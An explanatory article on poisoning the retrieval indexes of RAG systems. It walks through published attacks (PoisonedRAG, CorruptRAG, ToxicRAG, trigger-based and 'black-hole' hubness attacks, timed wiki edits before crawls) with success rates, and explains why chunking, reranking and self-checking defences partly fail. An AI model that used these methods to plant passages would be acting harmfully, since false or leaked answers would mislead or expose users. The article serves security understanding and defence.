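# Data poisoning and feedback loops in the retrieval indexes and embeddings of deployed AI systems

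## How does a deployed system build and refresh its retrieval index?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers questions by fetching documents from a collection, called its corpus, and giving them to a language model as context. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method with Wikipedia as the corpus, and companies now use it to answer questions from their own manuals, policies and support records. Much of its appeal is that a corpus is easier to keep current than a language model. A model stores what it learned in its weights, the numerical parameters that training sets, and *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that this knowledge is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. A corpus can be updated by editing a document, which also makes it easier to tamper with.

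The running example is an invented company whose support assistant draws on 200,000 chunks, which are pieces of documents that the system indexes and retrieves as single units. Each week 5,000 of them, or one in forty, are new or changed. They come from an internal wiki, support tickets and web pages that a crawler copies. Real products draw on similar sources. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* lists more than 100 ready-made connectors, which are programs that link outside services to the Microsoft 365 search index. They include connectors for the wiki systems Confluence and MediaWiki and the ticket systems Zendesk and Jira.

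### From a wiki page to an answer

Suppose an employee of the company rewrites the wiki page on refunds. At the next update, a connector collects the page and extracts its text, and the system cuts the text into chunks. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a chunk that is too long can obscure its central point, while one that is too short can break up the meaning of the text. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million separate chunks of 100 words.

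Commercial services use longer chunks by default, and the chunks overlap. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the documentation for a hosted retrieval service for developers, lists a default chunk size of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 400 of which are shared with the next chunk. Most sentences in a long document therefore appear in two chunks, as would a planted sentence or a customer's home address. OpenAI scheduled the Assistants interface for shutdown on August 26, 2026, but its current *Vector Stores* reference page lists the same default.

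An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. OpenAI's file search uses 256 numbers per chunk. The system stores each embedding in the retrieval index, along with the chunk's text and details such as its title and address. The index is a data structure for finding the embeddings nearest to a query.

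When a customer asks about refunds, the system embeds the question too and finds the chunks with the closest embeddings. OpenAI's service also rewrites the question for search, splits a complex one into several searches and runs a keyword search beside the vector search, so a chunk can match by exact wording or by similar meaning. A reranker then scores the candidates again, more finely, and picks the best. The software passes up to 20 chunks to the language model, within a limit of 16,000 tokens for the models current when OpenAI wrote the page, and the model writes its answer from the question and those chunks.

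Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, reduce this path to two expressions:

$$D_q = \mathcal{R}(q, \mathcal{D}), \qquad y = \mathcal{G}(q, D_q)$$

The retriever $\mathcal{R}$ takes the question $q$ and the corpus $\mathcal{D}$ and returns $D_q$, the k chunks that rank nearest to the question (the top-k). The generator $\mathcal{G}$, the language model, produces the answer $y$ from the question and those chunks.

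### How the index decides what is near

A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the question "How do I get a refund?" has the embedding (1, 2, 2), whose length is 3, and the index holds three chunks.

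| Chunk | Embedding | Length | Product with the question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refund procedure, from the wiki | (2, 3, 6) | 7 | 20 | 20/21 ≈ 0.95 |
| B: a ticket about a late refund | (4, 4, 2) | 6 | 16 | 16/18 ≈ 0.89 |
| C: office opening hours | (6, 2, −3) | 7 | 4 | 4/21 ≈ 0.19 |

With k = 2, the language model receives A and B. Suppose someone adds a fourth chunk with the embedding (2, 6, 9). Its length is 11, its dot product with the question's embedding is 32, and its similarity is 32/33, or about 0.97. The new chunk ranks first, A moves to second, and B drops out of the context, although B itself hasn't changed. Since the model receives only k chunks, adding one can also keep an existing chunk from reaching it.

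Lewis and colleagues ranked documents by the dot product of the query and document embeddings, without dividing by the embeddings' lengths as cosine similarity does. The two measures give the same order when all embeddings have the same length.

An exact search compares the question with every stored embedding, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. In *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search*, Malkov and Yashunin (2016) proposed a faster structure, the hierarchical navigable small world graph, or HNSW. Lewis and colleagues used it for their 21 million chunks. Each embedding is a node linked to some of its neighbours. The bottom layer contains all the nodes, and each layer above it contains a smaller random selection with longer links. A search starts in the top layer, moves from node to node towards the question, and drops to the next layer when no linked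 node is closer. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates and returns the nearest k.

The number of search steps grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of nodes. In exchange, the search sometimes misses a true neighbour. Its recall is the share of the k true nearest neighbours that it finds. To insert a new embedding, the algorithm runs nearly the same search, links the new node to neighbours it found, and trims the links of any neighbour that now has too many. The rest of the graph doesn't change, so a system can add one chunk without rebuilding the index.

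### Updates, re-embedding and user signals

The company can add its 5,000 weekly changes to the index in several ways. A weekly batch rebuild rereads all the sources and builds a new index to replace the old one. Incremental insertion embeds only new or changed text. Under continuous ingestion, each edit triggers its own small update, which makes the text retrievable within minutes or less.

Commercial systems combine full and incremental refreshes. A Microsoft setup guide from about 2024 lets administrators schedule both, at intervals from 15 minutes to four weeks. The incremental refresh is much faster because it skips unchanged items, but it also misses changes in permissions, and Microsoft tells administrators to keep running full refreshes as well. In Microsoft's Dynamics 365 connector, an incremental refresh does not process deletions either, so an item removed from the source stays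 in the index until the next full refresh. The SharePoint Server connector by default runs an incremental refresh every 15 minutes and a full refresh every day. If the rule on deletions holds there too, a bad page can enter the index within 15 minutes and stay retrievable for most of a day after its removal from the source. The schedule therefore helps determine the exposure window, the time during which users can retrieve a bad item.

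Some designs avoid keeping a lasting shared copy. Microsoft's federated connectors, which are in preview, fetch data live from the source when a user asks. This avoids stale entries, but it also gives a team no time to inspect a changed page before it reaches an answer. OpenAI's file search puts a file that a user attaches to a conversation in a separate store for that conversation, so a planted file can affect answers only in that conversation. By default, the store expires seven days after its last use.

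Re-embedding means computing the embeddings of existing documents again, usually with a new embedding model or new preprocessing. Embeddings from different models generally don't share a coordinate system, so the distance between a question embedded by the new model and a chunk embedded by the old one is meaningless. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, pairs training the retriever's encoder with rebuilding the index, whereas a team that keeps the encoder can change the index alone. Re-embedding takes so much computation that Lewis and colleagues froze the document encoder and trained only the question encoder, to avoid refreshing the index during training. For the invented company, changing models means computing 200,000 embeddings at once, 40 times the usual weekly load.

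Users also change the system, often without knowing it. A team can feed clicks and ratings into the ranking, so that chunks earlier users favoured rank higher for later ones, though the text stays the same. Stored conversations have a larger effect, because the system can embed them and retrieve them later like any other document. This is one form of write-back, the practice of storing a system's own outputs or interactions where it can later retrieve them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI agent's memory as part of the same kind of store as a document corpus. The system can also cache an answer and return it without retrieval when a similar question arrives, so a correction to the wiki doesn't affect that answer until the cached copy expires.

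Public documentation of these adjustments gives little detail. Microsoft's overview says that Copilot Search uses signals about users' roles, behaviours and working relationships to help tailor results, and that Microsoft Search ranks by query match, freshness and user context. It gives no weights, so an outsider cannot tell from it how many clicks it would take to change a document's rank.

### Who can write to the index

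In the invented company, text and signals reach the assistant by these routes:

| Route | Who can write |
|---|---|
| Wiki | Employees and contractors with editing rights; any program that has an editing account |
| Support tickets | Any customer who opens a ticket or replies to one; support agents |
| Crawled web pages | The owners of the site; people who post comments or forum messages on it; anyone who gains control of the site |
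| Clicks, ratings, stored conversations and cached answers | Any user of the assistant, to the extent that the company stores and reuses them |
| The ingestion process itself | Engineers and service accounts that choose the sources, run the updates or hold credentials for the index |

Customers can write tickets without a staff account, and people with no connection to the company can write the web pages in the index. Access controls on the index do little about this because they only restrict who can read an item. Microsoft's connectors copy an access list with each item and show the item only to people who may open it in the source system. The list does not establish whether a page is true or whether its author was authorized to write it. The connectors can also carry fields for who created an item and who last modified it, but administrators can leave some of these fields unassigned and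 lose an easy record of authorship.

### Manipulation, contamination and leakage

A poisoned passage is a text that someone places in the corpus on purpose to change what the system retrieves or answers. Arzanipour and colleagues define the attack formally. The attacker adds a set of documents $\mathcal{D}_{poi}$, which turns the corpus into $\mathcal{D}' = \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_{poi}$, and succeeds on a target question $q^*$ if the retriever returns at least one of them:

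$$\mathcal{R}(q^*, \mathcal{D}') \cap \mathcal{D}_{poi} \neq \emptyset$$

By this standard, an attack counts as successful even if the language model ignores the passage and answers correctly, so the success rate can exceed the share of answers that the attacker changed. The formula also covers only additions, but some attacks that Xu and colleagues survey edit documents already in the corpus, and the company's 5,000 weekly items include both new and changed chunks.

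Poisoning a model's training data differs from corpus poisoning because the planted text alters the model's weights during training. Every copy of the model then has the effect, and removing the original document does not undo it. Corpus poisoning leaves the weights unchanged and depends on retrieval for its effect. Once a team finds the planted passage and stops the system from retrieving it, the passage can no longer influence new answers, although cached answers and stored conversations may still repeat it.

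Researchers have studied how to plant malicious content in a retrieval store more than how to find it there. The survey by Xu and colleagues covers work up to April 30, 2026. Of its 64 attack papers, 42 begin by putting malicious content into the store, while 4 of its 56 defence papers work primarily on the store's integrity. These figures count publications and don't measure how often such attacks occur.

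Bad content also enters the index without an attacker. A wiki page may describe last year's refund terms, or an employee may paste a wrong answer from the assistant into the wiki, where the assistant later retrieves it. This accidental contamination can affect a customer as much as a deliberate lie, but a detector that looks for text tuned to rank highly or escape a filter may miss it, because nobody tuned it that way.

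Leaked text may be accurate, as when the index picks up a customer's address from a support ticket and the assistant repeats it to someone else. Arzanipour and colleagues define verbatim leakage as the appearance of part of the sensitive content in the response. In computer security terms, leakage violates confidentiality, while manipulation violates integrity when it changes an answer and availability when it makes the assistant refuse legitimate questions. Leakage and manipulation also need different remedies, because fact-checking can catch a false refund policy but not the disclosure of a correct address.

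### Why no retraining is necessary

A change to any of these kinds of content can alter the system's next response while the weights stay fixed, because the system looks up $D_q$ afresh for each question unless it serves a cached answer. Lewis and colleagues showed this in a laboratory pipeline. They built one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another from December 2018, then asked the same model who held each of 82 world leader positions that had changed hands between the two dates. With the 2016 index, the model named the 2016 leaders correctly in 70% of cases and the 2018 leaders in 4%. With the 2018 index, it named the 2018 leaders correctly in 68% of cases and the 2016 leaders in 12%.

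They presented this as an advantage and described the memory as "human-writable". The model still drew on its weights to some extent. On a standard set of search questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. Their generator was also small by present standards, with 400 million parameters, and they replaced the entire index. Someone who can only open a support ticket controls a few chunks out of 200,000, and attacks such as PoisonedRAG start from this much weaker position.

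## How can a few planted passages change an answer?

A planted chunk changes an answer only if the retriever returns it for the right question and the language model then follows it instead of the other chunks in its context. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. For a planted passage $p$, a target question $q^*$ and a false answer $y^*$, they are:

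$$p \in \mathcal{R}(q^*, \mathcal{D}'), \qquad \mathcal{G}(q^*, \{p\}) = y^*$$

To meet the generation condition, a planted passage must produce the false answer when it is the model's only context. Zou and colleagues reasoned that such a passage is also more likely to produce the false answer when it appears alongside other passages, though clean chunks that contradict it can still prevent this.

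### Places in the top-k

Suppose the assistant passes five chunks to the model, and the clean chunks most similar to a question about refunds score 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.75. A planted chunk must score above 0.75 to enter the context. At 0.86 it ranks first and pushes out the chunk at 0.75.

| Planted chunks at 0.86 | Clean chunks still in the context | Planted share of the context |
|---|---|---|
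| 0 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.77, 0.75 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.77 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.82, 0.80 | 60% |
| 5 | none | 100% |

With five planted chunks, the model receives no true information about refunds, even though the correct wiki page is still in the index. The size of the corpus matters only because a larger one is more likely to hold clean chunks that score above 0.86. The value of k has a more direct effect. If the assistant passed 20 chunks, the default in OpenAI's file search, the same five would fill a quarter of the context.

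### Getting retrieved is not enough

An attacker who has a copy of the embedding model can meet the retrieval condition for many questions at once. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, started from an ordinary passage and replaced its words piece by piece, using the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would move the passage's embedding closer to those of a group of sample questions. They then added passages made this way to a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia texts and tested them on new questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

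| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on search data | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

Contriever, which learned from raw text without labelled pairs of questions and passages, did far worse than the others. With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, every retriever in the table returned one for at least half of the questions. Passages tuned on one set of questions also worked on a corpus of financial texts, where 50 of them reached the top 20 for 94% of questions.

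The attack depends heavily on tuning the passages for the retriever the target uses. Passages tuned for one retriever succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of questions against a closely related one and on none against one from a different family. They also failed completely against BM25, a standard keyword search method. A service that runs keyword and vector search side by side is only partly protected, because a passage can still enter through vector search.

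Zhong and colleagues measured how highly planted passages ranked in retrieval, and most of their passages were nonsense text that made no claim. Zou and colleagues later ran the same attack in a full pipeline, where a model answered questions using the retrieved passages. The planted passages filled 99% of the context, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of the questions.

In PoisonedRAG, each planted text combines a false statement of about 30 words with a retrieval part that moves the text's embedding closer to the question's. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot read the corpus or query the retriever or the language model, and uses a copy of the question as the retrieval part. Detectors can look for this copy. The attacker must know the question in advance.

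Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three benchmarks and assigned each question a false answer. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and MS MARCO draws its texts from the web. They planted five texts per question in a laboratory pipeline that retrieved five chunks. These are the black-box results:

| Benchmark | Clean texts | Correct without attack, PaLM 2 | Attack success, PaLM 2 | Attack success, GPT-4 | Range over eight models |
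|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93% | 93–99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 92% | 89–96% |

A program counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. When the researchers checked the responses by hand, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. The eight models tested were PaLM 2, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, all of which are now out of date.

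Zou and colleagues also compared PoisonedRAG with texts that meet only one of the conditions, or meet both imperfectly. These are the results for Natural Questions with PaLM 2:

| Planted text | Planted share of the context | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Word salad tuned for retrieval, after Zhong and colleagues | 99% | 1% |
| Text tuned only to force the model's output | 0% | 2% |
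| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, the false statement alone filled 99% of the context and changed every answer, without any tuning for retrieval. A lie on the right subject can therefore be enough, and an honest mistake on a wiki page could be too.

Five planted texts were a tiny fraction of the millions in the collection, but they were enough to fill the entire context when the system retrieved only five chunks. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 chunks instead, the planted texts made up about 10% of the context, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high for such a small share of the context, and the longer context takes more computation for every question.

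The attack does little damage beyond the questions it targets. The pipeline retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of those answers changed. A team that monitors only average answer quality would probably not notice the attack.

### One passage per question

A single planted passage has to override up to four clean ones when the model receives five passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage and introduces CorruptRAG, an attack with two variants that it reports are more effective than earlier attacks. CorruptRAG's passage describes the correct answer as outdated and the false answer as current, so the clean passages no longer contradict it. AuthChain, another single-passage attack, presents a chain of supposed evidence backed by an authority.

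*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these attacks with a new one, in which the planted document gives a longer account of how the accepted answer changed and names several institutions that supposedly agree. The comparison allowed every attack one document per question and used four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. The table gives the range of success rates across the four models.

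| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

What a passage claims and how it addresses competing evidence can matter more than its rank. On MS MARCO, planted PoisonedRAG documents reached the top five for 88% of the questions but changed at most 43% of the answers. ToxicRAG documents reached the top five for only 66% of the questions but changed 61 to 63% of the answers.

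The exact success rates deserve little weight. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages, instead of 2.7 million, and added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the corpus was poisoned. Their retrieval counts also include documents planted for other questions. Each rate comes from a single run, and the attacks may have been tested on different samples of questions. ToxicRAG's success rate on Natural Questions is 88% in the main comparison but 71% in a later one with the same model, retriever and stated settings. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the strongest competing attack anywhere in the table. The broader finding that one well-argued document can often outweigh several clean ones is more reliable than the ranking of the attacks.

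### Other aims and triggers

An attacker may want something other than one particular false answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, trained a language model to write planted passages meant to install a chosen falsehood, tilt the answer on a disputed question, or produce any wrong answer. In each case the passage must meet the same retrieval condition, and only the effect it must have on the generator changes. A passage meant to cause refusals would have to make the model decline to answer a legitimate question. Such a passage needs no believable falsehood, so a fact-checker would have little to examine.

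In trigger-based poisoning, the attacker chooses a word or phrase and plants a passage meant to be retrieved only when a query contains it. AgentPoison, an attack on the memories and knowledge bases of AI agents, tunes the trigger and the planted passage together to make retrieval more likely. Ordinary test questions would rarely contain the trigger, so a team could test its index and miss the passage.

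### The black-hole attack

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, describe an attack that exploits a geometric weakness of embedding spaces and needs no target question. The centre of a large collection of embeddings is nearly empty, yet most embeddings lie closer to it than to one another. A vector placed there becomes a hub, a near neighbour of a great many others. The researchers call this "centrality-driven hubness" and the empty region a black hole.

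The reason shows up in a short calculation. Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be two of $n$ embeddings drawn independently from the same distribution, let $c$ be the average of all $n$, and let $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ be their total variance, summed over all dimensions. Then:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = 2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma), \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert x_i - c \rVert^2 = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$$

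For large $n$, the squared distance between two embeddings is on average twice the squared distance from either one to the centre. If the total variance is 1, the typical distance is about 1.41 between two embeddings and about 1 from an embedding to the centre.

This alone doesn't make the centre the nearest neighbour. Most towns are much closer to another town than to the middle of the country, because distances in two dimensions vary widely. In hundreds of dimensions, distances bunch tightly around their average, so even the nearest of many thousands of embeddings can be farther away than the centre. Li and colleagues prove this for normally distributed embeddings, provided, roughly, that the variance is spread over enough dimensions relative to the logarithm of $n$ and no single direction dominates. In their simulations, the centre was almost never the nearest point in 10 dimensions, but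 in 1,000 dimensions it could be the nearest for every point.

Text embeddings fall into many clusters by topic, which weakens the pull of a single centre. When the researchers planted vectors equal to 1% of the corpus around the overall centre, these took about 30% of the places in the top ten. They then divided the corpus into more than 3,000 clusters and spread the same number of vectors over the cluster centres. With exact search and three embedding models, the results were:

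| Corpus | Planted share of top-ten places | Questions with at least one planted result |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68–77% | 90–94% |
| Natural Questions | 47–58% | 70–80% |
| MS MARCO | 30–55% | 46–72% |

An HNSW index gave similar or slightly higher rates. The weakness is in the positions of the embeddings, so a different search structure doesn't fix it. Subtracting the average embedding and rescaling the vectors removes much of it. On HotpotQA, this cut the planted share from 77% to under 2%, which supports the geometric explanation. But the search then found only 59% of the true nearest neighbours, a serious loss for ordinary users.

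The attack requires more poisoned entries than PoisonedRAG and a different kind of access. One percent of HotpotQA is about 52,000 vectors, whereas PoisonedRAG plants five texts for each question. In the invented company's index, 1% would be 2,000 entries, or two-fifths of a normal week's changes.

The attacker also writes vectors directly and attaches text to them afterwards. A customer who opens a ticket cannot do that, because the company's embedding model computes the vector from the ticket's text. The attacker needs credentials for the index, or must persuade the company to import a dataset with precomputed embeddings. Li and colleagues poisoned copies of three such public datasets in the laboratory, and their planted vectors filled 71 to 76% of the top-ten places.

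The attack can work without reading the victim's own vectors. In another version, the researchers ran public questions through the same embedding model, grouped the resulting vectors into clusters and used the cluster centres. The planted vectors took more than 30% of the places on 10 of 14 corpora, including 98% on one about climate claims. The attack did poorly on the other four, where questions and documents lie close together in the embedding space.

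The attacker doesn't know what users will ask, so the planted text can't supply a false answer fitted to each question. The attack damages answers in general more than it steers any one of them. Li and colleagues poisoned LongRAG, a question-answering pipeline, and measured its F1 score, which is based on word overlap with the correct answer. The score fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA, and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a harder benchmark of questions that need several steps. Damage on this scale would be easier to notice than one false refund rule.

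### Older attacks in a fuller pipeline

PoisonedRAG adds each planted text to the index as a single short unit. A deployed system may split longer pages into chunks and then rerank the search results. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the danger because their test documents were too short for chunking to matter. In a longer document, a chunk boundary can split the planted text, leaving the words that match the question in one chunk and the false claim in the next. The retriever may then fail to return the claim, even if it returns the matching words.

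Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured the effect in June 2026. They ran several attacks first in a pipeline with only a retriever and a language model, then in one that also split documents into chunks and reranked the results. For GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the success rates were:

| Attack | Retriever and model only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
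| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP, the researchers' own attack | 93% | 92% |

The RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG are more recent attacks, from 2025 and 2026. Joint-GCG tunes its text against the retriever and the generator together. The same collapse appeared with all six language models and all three benchmarks. In the fuller pipeline, PoisonedRAG's success rate never exceeded 17%. With GPT-4o, 40% of answers on Natural Questions were correct under attack, compared with 45% without one.

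Nie and colleagues measured the effect of chunking by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole planted document's similarity to it. A value near 1 means that at least one chunk is about as similar to the question as the whole document is. With chunks of 128 characters, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.32, well below the 0.70 that a chunk needed to get through the reranker reliably. A reranker scores the question and the chunk together and ranks passages higher when they answer the question on their own, so a fragment scores poorly even when its embedding is close to the question's.

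CRCP builds passages meant to make sense even when split into chunks, and scores them with a reranker as it builds them. In the main experiments, the attacker had open models of the same type as the victim's. CRCP stayed above 88% in the fuller pipeline for every model and benchmark, so chunking and reranking mainly stop attacks that weren't designed to get past them.

The protection may also be smaller for a company with ordinary settings. Nie and colleagues used chunks of 128 to 512 characters, while OpenAI's default of 800 tokens is roughly 3,000 characters of English. A PoisonedRAG text of 30 words plus the question would usually fit inside an 800-token chunk, and a short support ticket would stay whole. Reranking would still apply, but the main comparison adds chunking and reranking together, so it doesn't show how much each achieves alone. The preprint's text and tables also disagree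 in places. For example, Nie and colleagues call the reranking term the most important part of CRCP, but their table shows a larger drop without the coherence term. The collapse of the older attacks is too large and regular to depend on such errors, but the exact percentages need to be independently replicated.

Reranking was less effective against the black-hole attack. When Li and colleagues passed more candidates to the reranker, the attack's success rate was still above 80% on all three question-answering benchmarks they tested, probably because planted entries already filled most of the candidate list and left the reranker few clean chunks to promote.

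An attack's success also depends on how the question is worded. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Hu and colleagues report that even slight rephrasing can halve the effect of existing attacks. The two studies tested different attacks and pipelines, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but customers who ask about refunds in their own words make a targeted attack harder.

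Newer language models made much less difference than the fuller pipeline did. In Nie and colleagues' simple pipeline, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 91% of Natural Questions targets with LLaMA-2-7B, released in 2023, and on 86% with Qwen3-Max, released in 2025. The older results for simple pipelines therefore still largely held with newer models, though the comparison includes none released in 2026.

### When the model doubts what it reads

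A language model can also reject a planted passage because it learned the correct answer in training. Some pipelines encourage such checks. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG against Self-RAG, which trains a model to decide when to use retrieved text and to criticize its own output, and against CRAG, which grades retrieved passages before use. The black-box attack succeeded 73 to 87% of the time with Self-RAG and 74 to 78% with CRAG, compared with 91 to 99% in the basic pipeline with PaLM 2. Part of the difference may be due to the pipelines using different language models.

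More recent methods of this kind also helped only partially. Nie and colleagues tested the CRCP attack against InstructRAG, in which the model writes out its reasons for trusting or rejecting the retrieved text, and Astute RAG, which compares that text with the model's own knowledge. InstructRAG lowered the attack's success rate by 7 to 18 percentage points and Astute RAG by 13 to 24, depending on the model and benchmark. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the rate fell from 92% to 84% with InstructRAG and to 73% with Astute RAG.

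Benchmarks probably overstate how well this defence works. Their questions are about public facts that a model may have seen many times in training, such as who played a part in a film. The model has no memory of the invented company's refund terms, so it can only compare a planted chunk with the other chunks.

Discounting retrieved text can also cause errors. When Lewis and colleagues swapped their 2016 index for the 2018 one, the model needed to follow the new documents over anything its weights still held about the old leaders. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG imitate that situation by presenting a false answer as an update. If a company instructs its model to discount any chunk that contradicts what it learned in training, the model may resist some of these attacks, but it will also reject some genuine changes.

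## What risk does the update schedule add?

An index holds copies of its sources, and a copy changes only when the system updates it. Suppose someone corrects a false refund rule on the company's wiki on Tuesday and the next crawl runs on Sunday. The assistant can keep quoting the false rule for five days, while an employee who checks the wiki will see only the corrected one.

Some public services lag by much more than a week. The Wikidata Embedding Project publishes embeddings for about 23 million entries in Wikidata, the database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia. A build from a May 2026 snapshot arrived on July 17, according to *Add Wikidata Vector Database to WMF infrastructure for easy access*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker of Wikipedia's parent foundation. The build therefore lacked at least six weeks of corrections when it appeared.

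### Corrections that don't replace the old text

Some scheduled updates leave bad text in the index after its source file is deleted. In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's hosted search service, a scheduled indexer picks up changed files but doesn't track deleted ones, according to Microsoft Azure's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage*. Entries for deleted files stay in the index unless, before the indexer's first run, the team sets up a "soft delete", which removes the search entry first and the file afterwards. If the team sets this up later, documents deleted in the meantime remain in the index even after a reset, and Microsoft suggests building a new index.

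An update can also add a correction without removing the old entry. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent's memory with an older note that a service runs on port 8000 and a newer note that it runs on port 8080. Both are about equally similar to a question about the port, so ranking by similarity doesn't favor the newer one. Similarity doesn't help the system find and replace the old note either, because a correction that changes one number is, on average, closer to the original than a paraphrase of the same fact. A rule that treats very similar texts as duplicates would therefore discard corrections.

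Cached results can also outlive a change to the page behind them, as *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) points out.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how much an outdated document affects models' answers. Models were given documents containing old advice in 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official advice had since reversed. With no instruction to trust the document, the old advice overturned 30% of the answers Llama had given correctly without retrieval, and 37% of Qwen's. An instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

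When the researchers changed only the date on which they asked the question, the models barely adjusted their answers. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. A company that stores a "last modified" date with each chunk should therefore expect only modest protection from it, since that date doesn't show whether the rule still applies.

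### A 30-minute edit

Suppose the company crawls a public wiki once a week. An outsider changes the refund rule there, and a volunteer restores the page 30 minutes later. A week has 168 hours, so if the edit comes at a random time, the chance that the crawler reads the page while it is wrong is

$$P = \frac{0.5}{168} \approx 0.003$$

or about 0.3%. If the outsider knows that the crawler reads the page at 2:00 every Sunday and makes the edit at 1:50, the crawler captures it almost surely. The false rule can then stay retrievable for up to 168 hours, although it was on the page for only half an hour.

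The table extends the example to other schedules, assuming that the crawler rereads the page every time and each new copy goes live immediately.

| Crawl interval | Chance of capturing a randomly timed edit | Average time in the index, random edit | Time in the index, timed edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.3% | 30 minutes | 168 hours |
| 1 day | 2.1% | 30 minutes | 24 hours |
| 1 hour | 50% | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
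| 15 minutes | 100% | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

A random edit has the same average exposure in every row because a longer crawl interval makes the edit less likely to be captured but keeps a captured edit in the index proportionally longer. Under a weekly crawl, most random edits never reach the index, and the few that do stay for a week. Knowing the schedule gives an attacker no advantage under a 15-minute crawl, but under a weekly crawl it lets the attacker time every edit to be captured and stay for the full week, which is 336 times the average exposure of a random edit.

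### Timed edits on Wikipedia

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines timed malicious edits to Wikipedia. The paper covers training data, not retrieval indexes, but both have the same weakness when software copies editable pages on a predictable schedule.

Wikipedia published snapshots of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each took nearly a day to make, and the software copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could usually use public records to predict, to within about 30 minutes, when the software would copy a given article. They made no edits themselves. To estimate how long a malicious edit would survive, they examined edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

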